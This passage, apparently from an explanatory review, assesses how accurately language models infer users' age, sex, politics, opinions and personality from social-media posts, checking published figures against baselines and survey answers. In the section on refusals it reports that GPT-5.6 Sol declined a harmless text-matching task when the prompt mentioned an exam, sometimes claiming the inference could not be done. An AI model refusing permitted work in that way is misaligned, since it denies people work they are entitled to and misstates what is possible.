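The network method answered for every user partly because its prompt bans the answer "Unknown" and calls for a best guess when the evidence is weak. The team compared its method with AutoProfiler and the single pass but not with a method that ignores the posts, so it is unclear how close guessing "male" for every user would have come to the 88.5%.

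The method cited the posts behind each answer. For a typical user, these made up 2.6% of the history for age and 3.1% for sex, or about a dozen posts, since users averaged 450 comments. Two members of the research team, who didn't know which posts the method had cited, judged that the cited posts supported the answer in 85% of cases. They said the same of 33% of random sets of posts, which suggests how easily people find support for a conclusion they have already read.

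To test whether the cited posts mattered, the team took 30 users whose two traits the method had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and rebuilt the network. The method still got 44 of the 60 traits right (73.3%), compared with 53 (88.3%) when the team deleted the same number of random posts instead. A random 3% of a history should rarely contain the decisive clue, so the seven errors after random deletion probably occurred because the method's results vary slightly between runs. That leaves about nine answers that depended on the cited posts in particular. For the 44 that stayed correct, either other comments supported the same inference or the method would have guessed correctly anyway, so a user can't rely on deleting a dozen posts to hide their age.

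In another test, GPT-4o was given only the cited posts and could answer "Unknown". It was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it was given the same number of random posts. PoSSUM uses only a user's latest 20 or 40 posts, which are more like a random sample than like the cited posts. It also uses the person's name, picture and profile text, and users may state their age outright, so it has better evidence than GPT-4o had with random posts. But when a profile doesn't reveal someone's demographics, 20 posts will often be too few to infer them.

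### Usernames checked against survey answers

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to measuring what a pollster needs to know. They gave GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the usernames of 1,384 people who had answered a survey, and asked each model to pick a category for gender, age, social class and politics. They call nearly all the scores "substantially above random chance", but the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the most common category, is harder to beat. They report that 55% of the original sample was female but give no breakdown for the other traits, so those baselines have to be estimated.

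GPT-4o inferred gender correctly 78% of the time and o3 79%. Answering "female" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time, so the models made about half as many mistakes.

For age, GPT-4o scored 72% and o3 scored 90%. Always answering "25 to 64" would be right roughly 75% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. This estimate uses the sample's median age of 33. It assumes that the younger half is spread evenly from 18 to 32, which would put about a quarter of the whole sample between 25 and 32, and that nearly all of the older half is under 65.

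The seven years between the survey and the test make this result harder to interpret, and Alizadeh and colleagues describe no adjustment for them. If they made none, a participant who was 20 in the survey is still labelled 19–24, and a model that correctly recognises a 27-year-old is marked wrong. If they did adjust, the test measures very little. The recruitment site, Prolific, accepts only adults, so every participant was at least 25 by 2025, and always answering 25–64 would be right for everyone under 65. Either way, o3's 90% doesn't show that it can tell a 30-year-old from a 60-year-old, since both are in the same band.

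Social class has the same problem, because the middle answers were merged. GPT-4o scored 88%, but calling everyone middle class would do at least as well unless more than 12% of participants described themselves as simply "lower class" or "upper class". The o3 scores, which ranged from 18% to 65% depending on the prompt, suggest that "middle" was by far the most common label. It is hard to score 18% on a three-way choice without repeatedly choosing the rarer categories.

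The political results are the weakest, with GPT-4o right 59% of the time and o3 42%. The merged "moderate" category included people who had called themselves somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative, so a model that labelled a somewhat liberal person liberal was marked wrong. Answering "moderate" for everyone would be more accurate than GPT-4o unless more than 41% of participants had called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative, which would be unusual. GPT-4o was also significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates. The merging explains only part of the low accuracy, because it also made liberals and conservatives easier to recognise by leaving only people with strong views in those categories.

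All these figures come from the prompt that performed best overall of the six the team tried on the same accounts, so they slightly overstate the models' accuracy. On gender, GPT-4o scored between 60% and 78% depending on the prompt, and o3 between 59% and 79%. Replacing the username with a link to the same account's profile lowered GPT-4o's score from 78% to 65%, so some of the errors must come from how the model searches for the account and not from anything the person posted.

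### Accounts with almost nothing to read

The same team also tested its models on the 27 accounts of invented people that X had not suspended. GPT-4o correctly inferred gender for 93% of them, age for 45%, class for 52% and politics for 48%. o3 was correct on gender for 93%, age for 31%, class for 41% and politics for 52%.

Neither model did better than a coin toss at inferring whether the invented people were liberal or conservative. This is odd, because GPT-4o had written the posts to show each person's politics, and one of them reads "Pro-faith, pro-family, pro-freedom". The models may have seen few of the posts, because the accounts were public for only 24 hours before the test. The team had found that models need 24 to 48 hours to pick up new posts, so it waited two days after the last one, but it kept the accounts private during those two days.

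An accuracy figure can mean little. Meta's browsing model, a small version of Llama 3, scored 52% on politics, the same as o3, even though it recognised no conservatives and in effect called everyone a liberal. It also labelled no accounts female.

The models inferred gender and politics about as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones. For gender, this suggests that they relied mostly on the name. For politics, the result doesn't show how they guessed, since they were at chance for the active accounts too. The models assign an age, class and party even to people whose accounts no longer exist, and researchers can't distinguish these outputs from those for active accounts unless they check.

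### Five minutes of activity

In most of these studies, the users had been posting for months or years. *The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media, 2026) measured how much GPT-4o could infer from a few minutes of activity. The researchers recruited 262 people through Prolific to use an imitation social network where every other "user" was a language model. Participants set up a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. They learned only afterwards that the study was testing profiling, and 218 of them received a report of what GPT-4o had inferred.

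GPT-4o's guesses matched participants' Prolific records 78% of the time for gender and 43% for age, and its wrong guesses about age tended to be too young. Men made up 52% of participants, so GPT-4o did much better on gender than it would have by always guessing male. The age result is much weaker. The largest ten-year age group, 25 to 34, contained 37% of participants, so if the reports used groups of similar width, always guessing that group would have been right almost as often.

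Both studies recruited through Prolific, so this sample also gives a rough idea of the age baseline in the survey test. Here, 88% of participants were between 25 and 64. If the 2018 sample was similar, o3's 90% is hardly better than always guessing that range.

Before the study, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 single Reddit posts, and it got 76% on gender and 41% on age. Its scores in the study were two points higher on each trait, a difference well within chance for samples of this size, though they call it a marked improvement and credit the likes and follows. Participants who did more on the site rated GPT-4o's guesses slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.09. The trend reversed for people with more than 25 actions, many of whom had liked posts in quick succession. Some participants had also deliberately entered false details.

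Older methods can still do better than large language models on single posts. RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the team had trained on several thousand labelled Reddit posts, scored 66% on age, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o on gender, at 72%. Pagan and colleagues found that, given single posts by survey respondents, Claude did no better on six traits than always guessing the most common category.

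### Comparing the figures

The studies agree better than they seem to, once one allows for the users who were left out. Staab and colleagues were reasonably sure of the sex of 279 of their 520 users, and GPT-4 was right about 97.8% of those. If it had guessed at random for the other 241, it would have been right about 76% of all 520, which is close to the 78% and 79% that models scored against people's own answers. The same calculation can't be done for age, because a blind guess at age can be anything from nearly useless to nearly always right, depending on the group.

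The high accuracy figures seem to describe people who reveal the trait, and for them the models are about as accurate as a careful reader. The lower figures describe everyone in a sample, including people who reveal nothing. The lower figures are usually the relevant ones for polls and studies of public opinion, which have to label every account.

The evidence is weaker for location, income and education. Participants in the imitation network rated GPT-4o's guess at their region, but some had typed the answer into their profile. None of these tests compares inferred income or education with what the person reported. GPT-4's scores of 63% to 73% in the table come from people whose income or education a reader could work out, so its accuracy among all users is probably lower. The closest anyone came to checking income against a survey was a test of social class, but that test can't distinguish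 a good model from one that calls everyone middle class.

Newer models may do better, but the recent studies don't measure this. *GraphProfiler*, which appeared in September 2026, uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Polarization by Default*, also from 2026, labels X authors with two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The two agreed 79% of the time when given the author's profile text and 70% without it. Model size made a large difference in 2023, when the smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% on the Reddit labels and the largest 66%. The best current models are far more capable than all of these, so they should catch more indirect clues. But they can't find evidence that a user never posted, and this missing evidence limits accuracy on whole samples.

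Sex and age are the only traits that all the main tests cover. The table groups the tests by where the correct answers came from. Accuracy on sex can be compared across rows because every test offers the same two answers, but accuracy on age can't be, because each study defines a correct answer differently.

| Test and model | Where the right answers came from | Sex | Age | Why the figures are high or low |
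|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | Researchers who read the comments | 97.8% | 78.3%, within five years | Covers only people whose trait a reader could work out |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues, GPT-4 | Profiles that GPT-4 invented | 92.8% | 69.4%, within five years | Leaves out traits a reader missed, but the invented users never state a trait outright |
| *GraphProfiler*, GPT-4o | Tags that Reddit users chose | 88.5% | 80.8%, within five years or in a compatible range | Long histories and loose matching raise the scores, and removing direct statements lowers them |
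| Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o | Survey answers from 2018 | 78% | 72%, four bands | Includes people who reveal little, and most people fall in one age band |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, o3 | Survey answers from 2018 | 79% | 90%, four bands | The same, so answering "25 to 64" for everyone may score nearly as well on age |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o | Records at the recruitment site | 78% | 43% | Only a few minutes of activity, and some participants gave false details |

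## How accurately party, vote and opinions are inferred

GPT-4o can tell committed Republicans from committed Democrats about 80% of the time by reading their Reddit comments, even when comments in political forums are excluded. Most people are not committed partisans, though, and accuracy has been much lower in tests on more ordinary users. Opinions on particular issues are also hard to infer, because a person can post one thing about vaccines or a president and give a different answer in a survey.

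### Telling Republicans from Democrats

Lee and colleagues tested two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 members of Debate.org, a site where two people argue over a proposition. On their profiles, 1,776 had identified as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. The team combined everything a person wrote in one debate into a single text, which gave 22,265 texts.

The second group was 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats on Reddit, whom the team had labelled by their standing in r/Conservative or r/democrats in September 2024. Because the labels came from those two forums, the team excluded the users' comments there. That left about 23 texts per user, one for each other forum.

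Debate.org sorts its debates into 23 subjects, such as religion and music. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into the same subjects based on their descriptions, and the researchers counted every subject except "Politics" as general. The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1, which is close to accuracy here because the parties are evenly balanced.

| Texts that GPT-4o read | One text at a time | All of a user's texts combined |
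|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, general subjects | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, general subjects | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |

Across all subjects combined, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on single Debate.org texts and 0.624 on single Reddit texts. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model that researchers can run on their own computers, scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit.

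The right-hand column uses the maximum-confidence rule, which counts only the texts the model rated with its highest confidence. The confidence-weighted average performed almost as well, with 0.772 on general Reddit texts, and the majority vote usually performed worst.

Ignoring the other texts helps because most of them reveal nothing about party. GPT-4o gave low ratings to most of the Reddit texts, and one comment about abortion can reveal more about a person's party than twenty about recipes. On general Debate.org texts, the maximum-confidence rule used only about 30% of each person's writing.

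The rule assigns a party even when a user's highest rating is low. Dana, the invented nurse, mentions Washington only in her ambiguous post about the price of eggs, so that post alone would probably determine the party she is assigned.

A longer history gives the model more chances to find a revealing text. When the team repeated the test on a fifth of the data at a time, the score on general Reddit texts fell from 0.799 to 0.689, probably because each user then had only four or five texts.

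### Where the clues come from

Language models can infer party almost as well from what people write about some other subjects as from what they write about politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.750 from politics, 0.742 from religion, 0.698 from science and 0.687 from health. It did worse on sports, music, fashion and movies. Llama did well on largely the same subjects, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. Scores tended to be higher for subjects whose debates were worded like political ones or drew many of the same people.

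To see which words mattered, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all texts containing each word. Words such as "abortion", "tax" and "climate" ranked high, as did "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats on Reddit mentioned Taylor Swift far more often than Republicans did, so her name alone is a clue to a user's party. Both parties used "minimum wage" about equally often, so for those texts the model probably relied on what people said about it.

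The general texts on Reddit contain a lot of politics, partly because the team collected them less than two months before a presidential election. GPT-4o also sorted the forums using only their descriptions, and put r/MarchAgainstNazis under "Society", r/FOXNEWS under "News" and r/climateskeptics under "Science". The 0.799 figure therefore overstates how well GPT-4o can infer a party from non-political comments.

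Lee and colleagues checked this by training a classifier on half the users to recognise political text, then using it to remove such text from the other half's general comments. After this filtering, GPT-4o scored 0.722 for whole users, and Llama, which had done worse on nearly everything else, scored 0.745. The classifier's macro F1 at telling political text from the rest was only 0.673, so some political text must have remained. On Debate.org, the same procedure gave 0.670, close to the original 0.685.

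Overall, GPT-4o is right about seven times in ten when it infers a committed partisan's party from mostly non-political writing. The paper doesn't report how accurately people do the same task. The five people who checked the forum labels read comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, which were not given to the models.

### Why ordinary users are harder

Lee and colleagues write that their users were more willing than average to reveal their politics. Researchers knew long before language models that testing on such users inflates accuracy. Earlier studies, one of them co-written by Derek Ruths, had reported that classifiers could tell Republicans from Democrats on Twitter more than 90% of the time. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, showed that this accuracy held only for the kind of people those studies had tested.

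They ran one classifier, which used people's words, hashtags and tweeting habits, on three groups:

- 397 governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. The classifier was right about 91% of them.
- 1,837 users whose profiles declared a party or ideology, along the lines of "Republican and loving it!". It was right about 84%.
- 262 users who mentioned politics but declared nothing. It was right about 68%.

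In the last group, 157 were Democrats, so labeling everyone a Democrat would have been right 60% of the time. The classifier was eight percentage points more accurate.

Even these 262 people were unusually easy to classify by party. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 American users whose profiles didn't mention a party and kept those who had used a political hashtag that both parties share. Five paid readers then saw up to ten of each person's political tweets, and the team kept a user only if at least three readers named the same party. This left roughly 3% of the original 10,000. The other 97% had no label to test against, so the 68% figure doesn't cover them.

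One weakness of this study is that readers labeled its third group. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead recruited 3,938 American Twitter users who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each. They dropped 399 people who had answered "apathetic" or "other". For comparison, they collected 13,651 users who followed all four well-known politicians chosen from one side, such as Bernie Sanders and Joe Biden, and none of the four from the other.

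They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. A coin toss scores 0.5. Using only political words, their classifier scored:

- 0.972 on the people selected by whom they followed
- 0.785 on very liberal against very conservative survey respondents
- 0.679 on liberals against conservatives
- 0.590 on moderate liberals against moderate conservatives

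Much of the drop comes from how few political words the survey respondents used in their tweets. About one word in 35 was political among the people selected by whom they followed, compared with one in 130 among respondents at either end of the survey scale and about one in 280 among moderates. The team's best method placed people at the correct point on the seven-point scale 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

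A language model might avoid the problems of these older classifiers, which came partly from how they were trained. When Cohen and Ruths trained their classifier on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 54% and 72%, because politicians, activists and ordinary users talk about politics differently. A language model has already been trained on text from all these groups and needs no examples from the researcher.

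But the results from Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues suggest that training was not the main obstacle. Their classifier trained on the 13,651 followers of politicians scored 0.625 on the moderate liberals and conservatives, and one trained on those moderates scored slightly lower, at 0.590. Both scores are low, as one would expect if the tweets contain few clues. GPT-4o did not have this training problem, yet when Alizadeh and colleagues tested it on survey respondents, it correctly classified only 59% of them as liberal, moderate or conservative.

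Another problem with Lee and colleagues' two-way choice is that it has no option for people who belong to neither party. Suppose that of 100 adults, 35 are Republicans, 35 are Democrats and 30 are neither. A model that must assign everyone a party and is right about 80% of the partisans labels 56 of the 100 people correctly. If its accuracy on partisans is 68%, as it was for Cohen and Ruths's quieter users, it labels 48 correctly. In both cases, it labels all 30 non-partisans as Republicans or Democrats. A "neither" option would help only if the model could recognise such people, which is hard because a moderate and a partisan who never discusses politics can have much the same post history.

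### What people post and what they tell a survey

For opinions on issues, most studies test a model against readers' judgments of posts. *Whose Values?* (2025), a careful example, had 1,079 people rate 5,211 social-media posts for 19 basic values, with about six people reading each post. These ratings measure what a post conveys to strangers, so a model that reproduced them perfectly could still be wrong about what the person who wrote the post values.

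Only the person who wrote a post can say whether the opinion labelled in it matches the one they hold. Joseph and colleagues could check this because they had survey answers from the people whose tweets they labelled. The survey ran in 2020 and early 2021, and two members of the team labelled each of 1,372 tweets.

The table compares the labels with the survey. It leaves out tweets that either reader labelled with no confidence. The last two columns also leave out people who were neutral in the survey, whom the readers almost never recognised as neutral.

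| Issue | Survey answers: for / neutral / against | Labels that matched the survey over 90% of the time | Labels that often contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32% / 8% / 60% | Pro-Trump | Anti-Trump: about 25% came from people who backed Trump in the survey |
| Masks | 66% / 18% / 15% | Anti-mask | Pro-mask: about 30% came from people who opposed masks in the survey |
| Vaccines | 43% / 44% / 14% | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine: about 30% came from people who opposed vaccination in the survey |
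| Lockdowns | 60% / 37% / 3% | Anti-lockdown | Pro-lockdown: readers often disagreed with each other |

The row on Trump is effectively a test of inferred votes, because the survey asked people whom they would vote for or had voted for. A quarter of the people who sounded anti-Trump in a tweet had named Trump in the survey.

When the readers and the survey disagreed, the readers had usually put the person on the liberal side. Twitter users leaned left at the time, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced which opinions people were willing to post.

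Timing explains some of the mismatch between the tweets' labels and the survey answers. The survey asked about vaccines while companies were still developing them, but most of the tweets came later, many from people announcing that they had just had their shots. Some of these people had said in the survey that they were very unlikely to get vaccinated, so the label and the survey answer were both correct but described their views at different times.

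Changes of mind can't be the whole explanation, though. Many people had answered the survey more than once, and whatever the time gap, two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did.

The figures in the table depend on the sample, for which the team picked nearly equal numbers of supporters, neutrals and opponents on each issue. In the survey, supporters of vaccination outnumbered opponents by three to one. If the readers made mistakes at the same rates in a sample with that mix, about one in eight pro-vaccine labels would contradict the survey, instead of three in ten. Anti-vaccine labels would become less reliable, because there would be more supporters to mistake for opponents. To work out how often a label is wrong, pollsters therefore need to know how common the opinion is, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

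Each label was also based on a single tweet. A model with someone's whole history should do better, especially on lockdowns, where one tweet often contained little about the policy. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident, and their agreement on those was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

Some causes of error would remain even with more tweets. Joseph and colleagues found that people seemed to tweet about an issue mainly once they had made up their minds, whereas a survey also reaches people who are still deciding. Old posts can also mislead. One person in the study retweeted a pro-mask message from Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida. Scott went on to give messages both for and against masks, so a retweet of him meant something different a few months later.

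Joseph and colleagues argue that neither tweets nor surveys are simply the better source. But a pollster who wants to replace interviews still needs inferences that match the survey answers.

### Comparing totals, and linking accounts

Linking people's tweets to their survey answers is slow and requires consent, so some researchers compare group totals instead. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) describes a panel of 21,576 British Twitter users with 13.6 million tweets. The team asked a language model survey questions about the government, Boris Johnson and the National Health Service, then compared its answers with YouGov polls that put the same questions to about 2,000 people.

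The two samples contained different people, so comparing them can show whether the model's estimate of public opinion rises and falls with YouGov's, but not whether the model is right about any one user. The total would still be right if the model mistook as many supporters for opponents as opponents for supporters.

Brady West, Martin Slawski and Emanuel Ben-David studied 448 survey panel members who had agreed to share their Twitter accounts. Their study appeared in *Exploring the Methodological Choices, Challenges and Solutions*, a journal issue edited by Gibson and Buskirk (2025). They predicted where each person stood on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, using the number of tweets the person had posted and four traits that other programs had inferred from the account: gender, age group, party and gun ownership.

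The study's best method had a mean squared error of 1.63, so its estimates were typically off by about 1.3 points. That is a large error for people near the middle, because guessing "moderate" for everyone would miss those who are "slightly liberal" or "slightly conservative" by only one point. The method was not a language model and used only five numbers per person, so a language model given the tweets themselves might do better.

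They were mainly interested in wrong links, which happen when a respondent mistypes a username or gives someone else's. Wrong links make inferences look less accurate than they are, because one person's posts are compared with another person's answers. To measure the effect, the team deliberately scrambled some of the links. The mean squared error rose only from 1.63 to 1.68 with 10% of the links wrong, and to 1.93 with 40% wrong. A few wrong usernames are therefore unlikely to account for gaps as large as those Joseph and colleagues found.

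None of these studies compares a language model's labels on specific issues with the same users' own answers. The closest is the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, which covered general political leaning.

### What a correlation says about one person

Personality was one of the first psychological traits that researchers tried to infer with language models. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used data from 1,000 people who had taken a 100-question personality test through a Facebook app between 2007 and 2012 and donated their status updates. The test measured the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates, 20 at a time, and rated every trait from 1 to 5.

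The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own scores (range 0.22 to 0.33), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were close to their maximum after far fewer than 200 updates. A classifier that other researchers had trained for this purpose on Facebook text averaged 0.37.

A correlation of 0.29 is a real relationship, but it predicts an individual's score poorly. Suppose GPT-4 rates Dana as more extraverted than 84% of users, and that both GPT-4's ratings and users' test scores follow a bell curve. The best estimate is then that her test score is higher than 61% of users', and there is a 62% chance that she is above average, compared with 50% without the rating. There is a 90% chance that her score falls between the 10th and 97th percentiles. Without the rating, that range would run from the 5th to the 95th.

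Political leaning is only slightly easier to infer on this measure. Predictions from the best method that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues tried correlated at 0.37 with people's self-reported leaning, even after leaving out moderates. At that correlation, Dana's 62% would become 65%.

Part of the difficulty is that the trait itself is hard to judge. For 68 of the Facebook users, friends had also filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' answers had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own. This small sample suggests that GPT-4 did about as well as people who knew the user. GPT-4's correlation of 0.29 may also be closer to the highest achievable than it looks, because a person's own answers are an imperfect measure too.

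Peters and Matz also report that the inferences were more accurate for women and for younger people. On several traits, the models' ratings were closer to people's own scores for women than for men. But the correlations were no higher among women, so the models were no better at telling which women were more agreeable, for example, than at telling which men were. The age difference appeared with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4.

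Both models also got group averages wrong. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on neuroticism, which was the largest sex difference, and the sexes did not differ significantly on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion. The models instead rated women higher on those three traits and found no difference in neuroticism.

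## Where the errors come from

When a model gets someone's age or party wrong, it has usually either had too little information or given too much weight to a weak clue. Refusals, misleading accounts and the passage of time also cause errors. Some of these causes would remain no matter how capable the model was.

### Too little evidence

Pagan and colleagues had models infer nine traits of survey respondents from single posts on X. The posts averaged 92 characters, and more than half contained a link. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered a guess for 75% to 99% of them, depending on the trait. It was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female", and about ideology 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always answering "center". On the other seven traits, including race, it did no better than always naming the most common category.

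A model can default to "White" without being prejudiced. Of every 1,000 people in that sample, 787 were White and 86 were Black. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of posts by Black authors and 2% of posts by everyone else. If each person writes one post, the phrase appears in about 9 posts by Black authors, 16 by White authors and 2 or 3 by others. "White" is still the best guess, even though the phrase is five times as common among Black authors. For "Black" to be a better guess than "White", a clue would have to be more than nine times as common among Black authors as among White ones. For Hispanic authors, who made up 52 of the 1,000, it would have to be more than 15 times as common.

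The single-post test can't show how well models infer race from hundreds of posts, because a longer history can contain more clues. If a second, unrelated clue of the same strength appears elsewhere in the account, the chance that the author is Black rises from about 32% to about 70%, and the best guess changes. The test is a better guide to accounts that reveal little, and any large sample contains many of those.

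A model that is forced to choose will fall back on a default, but some models do so even when they are free to decline. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clue about who was asking, and had them infer five traits of the person. Each trait had two options, such as urban or rural, but only "unknown" counted as correct. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. From a question about what to know before going on a cruise, for example, one model inferred that the person was a well-off, educated White woman from a city, partly on the grounds that women tend to plan their leisure travel in advance.

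Across all the questions, most models that guessed favoured male, White, urban, highly educated and high-status askers. The models seem to default to the kind of person they associate with that type of text, not simply to the largest groups in the population, since neither men nor high-status people are a majority. The default also depends on the options and the material. When GPT-4o labelled X users for PoSSUM, its most speculative labels were more often low or middle incomes than high ones. A default to the largest group hides everyone else, and a default to any other group also distorts the totals.

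Panda and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to abstain substantially reduced unsupported guesses. The prompt in *Polarization by Default* instructs the model to rely only on explicit or strongly implied evidence and includes the words "Do not guess."

### Filling in a trait from a stereotype

Stereotype-based inference means filling in a trait from what is typical of a group instead of from evidence about the person. When one prompt covers all the traits, as PoSSUM's does, the model can infer a person's education or ethnicity from its own guess about their vote. The table then records both as separate facts, although the second is based on the first.

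Even a guesser who knows the true rates can exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose that 55 of 100 Democratic voters and 40 of 100 Republican voters have a degree, and that their posts reveal their party but not their education. The most accurate rule based on party alone is to guess "degree" for every Democrat and "no degree" for every Republican, which is right for 55 Democrats and 60 Republicans, or 115 of the 200 voters. But under this rule, all the Democrats and none of the Republicans are recorded as having degrees, when the true gap is 15 points.

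Models may also start with an exaggerated idea of how much Republicans and Democrats differ. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of how members of each party answer survey questions with the actual answers. The models generally overstated the differences, and did so more than people who made the same estimates. Llama 3 8B was an exception.

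A real association can still be a poor guide to an individual. In Pagan and colleagues' sample, 49% of posts by people aged 65 or over were about news and social issues, compared with 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. But knowing that a post is about news raises the chance that its author is 65 or over only from 18% to about 25%, so a model that predicted "65 or over" from the topic alone would be wrong about three times in four.

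To isolate the effect of stereotypes, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each had six rounds, and the user's sentences were fixed except for one blank, as in "I often eat {}, it's my favorite food." The researchers filled the blanks with either neutral items, such as bread, or items stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

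The researchers ran the conversations on three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each model, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict which group the model is representing, or returns "no information". The probe's output indicated that Gemma represented the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations with neutral items and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

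The models often made the inference without stating it. When asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A form that requires an answer for every trait would presumably bring out the same associations.

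Stereotypes had less effect when users stated their race or gender at the start and then mentioned things typical of another group, but the probe still found Llama assigning the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Adjusting the model's internal state towards the stated identity could correct this. For users who had not stated an identity, adjusting it towards "no information" mostly failed, and made some answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

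These conversations are denser in stereotypes than a real account, and other experiments suggest that the type of clue matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same questions, on subjects such as medical advice and salaries. They indicated the user's age, gender or race in six ways, using names, direct statements and past conversations. The models' average answers were similar across the six, but the gaps between groups varied, and direct statements produced larger gaps than subtler clues. The study measured the models' advice rather than the traits they inferred, but it still gives reason to doubt that an experiment with foods and hobbies can predict how large the errors are in a real post history, where dozens of clues point in different directions.

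Writing style can mislead a model in the same way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, ending "I am unsure if I am happy", while the 45-year-old wrote mostly about hockey tickets. GPT-4o attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 34 of 42 attempts, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 38 of 42. Random matching would have made that mistake in about 28 of 42. Claude Fable 5 made it in 3 of 36.

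This test can't show how common the error is, because its three texts run against the stereotype by design and no people attempted the same task. But it may help explain why GPT-4o tended to guess too young when it got ages wrong on the imitation social network that Yu and colleagues built. If a model treats formal writing as a sign of age and casual writing as a sign of youth, it will guess too old for a teenager writing for a teacher and too young for an adult chatting online.

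### Refusals

Letting a model decline to guess prevents many bad guesses, but it also changes which people the results include. In the single-post test, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for most posts, and the posts they did answer were probably the most revealing.

A model that labels only some accounts can misstate a group's makeup even if every label is correct. In a sample of 50 women and 50 men, for example, 30 of the women but only 15 of the men might mention something that reveals their sex. If the model labels only those 45 accounts, all correctly, two-thirds of the labeled accounts will be women. Researchers can correct this for sex by weighting the results to match the census, but they can't do the same for votes or opinions, because the true proportions are what they are trying to find out.

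A model sometimes declines for reasons other than a lack of evidence, contrary to what the example assumes. In Lee's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, and in 12 of those the prompt had mentioned that the texts came from a community-college biology final. The texts were the same in every session, so the evidence about the writers' ages hardly differed. Some of the model's replies included the claim that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

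Models also differ so much in how often they decline to infer a trait that switching models can change the sample. On the neutral questions that Panda and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 would have filled nearly every row and GPT-5 almost none. Some models declined more often for certain traits. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, inferred the asker's education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom inferred race or gender. A table from such a model looks cautious because most of the race and gender entries are blank, even though the education column consists of guesses.

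### When the account misrepresents the person

People choose what to post and who to write it for. The 17-year-old wrote formally because a teacher would read his answer. Lee added one sentence to the prompt, telling models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy then rose from 63% to 84%, and Claude Fable 5, already at 94%, made no mistakes in 72 matches. The added sentence had no detectable effect on Grok 4.5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek V4.

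Irony and quotation are harder to interpret when the model can't see what a post responds to. In the sample that Pagan and colleagues used, about a third of the posts were replies, and another 7% quoted someone else's post. If Dana, the invented nurse, replied "Great plan, can't lose" to a senator's post about hospital budgets, a model that saw only her words might count her as a supporter. A person reading the whole exchange would probably recognise the sarcasm.

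Some accounts also have more than one writer. If one spouse writes the hockey posts and the other writes the rest, no single set of traits is correct for the account. People who run parody and role-play accounts deliberately write as someone else. Accuracy tests seldom measure these problems, because researchers tend to remove ambiguous accounts first.

Alizadeh and colleagues put invented users on X, and X left 27 of the accounts up. A poll that included them would have 27 respondents who don't exist, and a better model would only infer their made-up traits more accurately. PoSSUM's bot filter might not catch them, because it usually checks only the profile and a single post.

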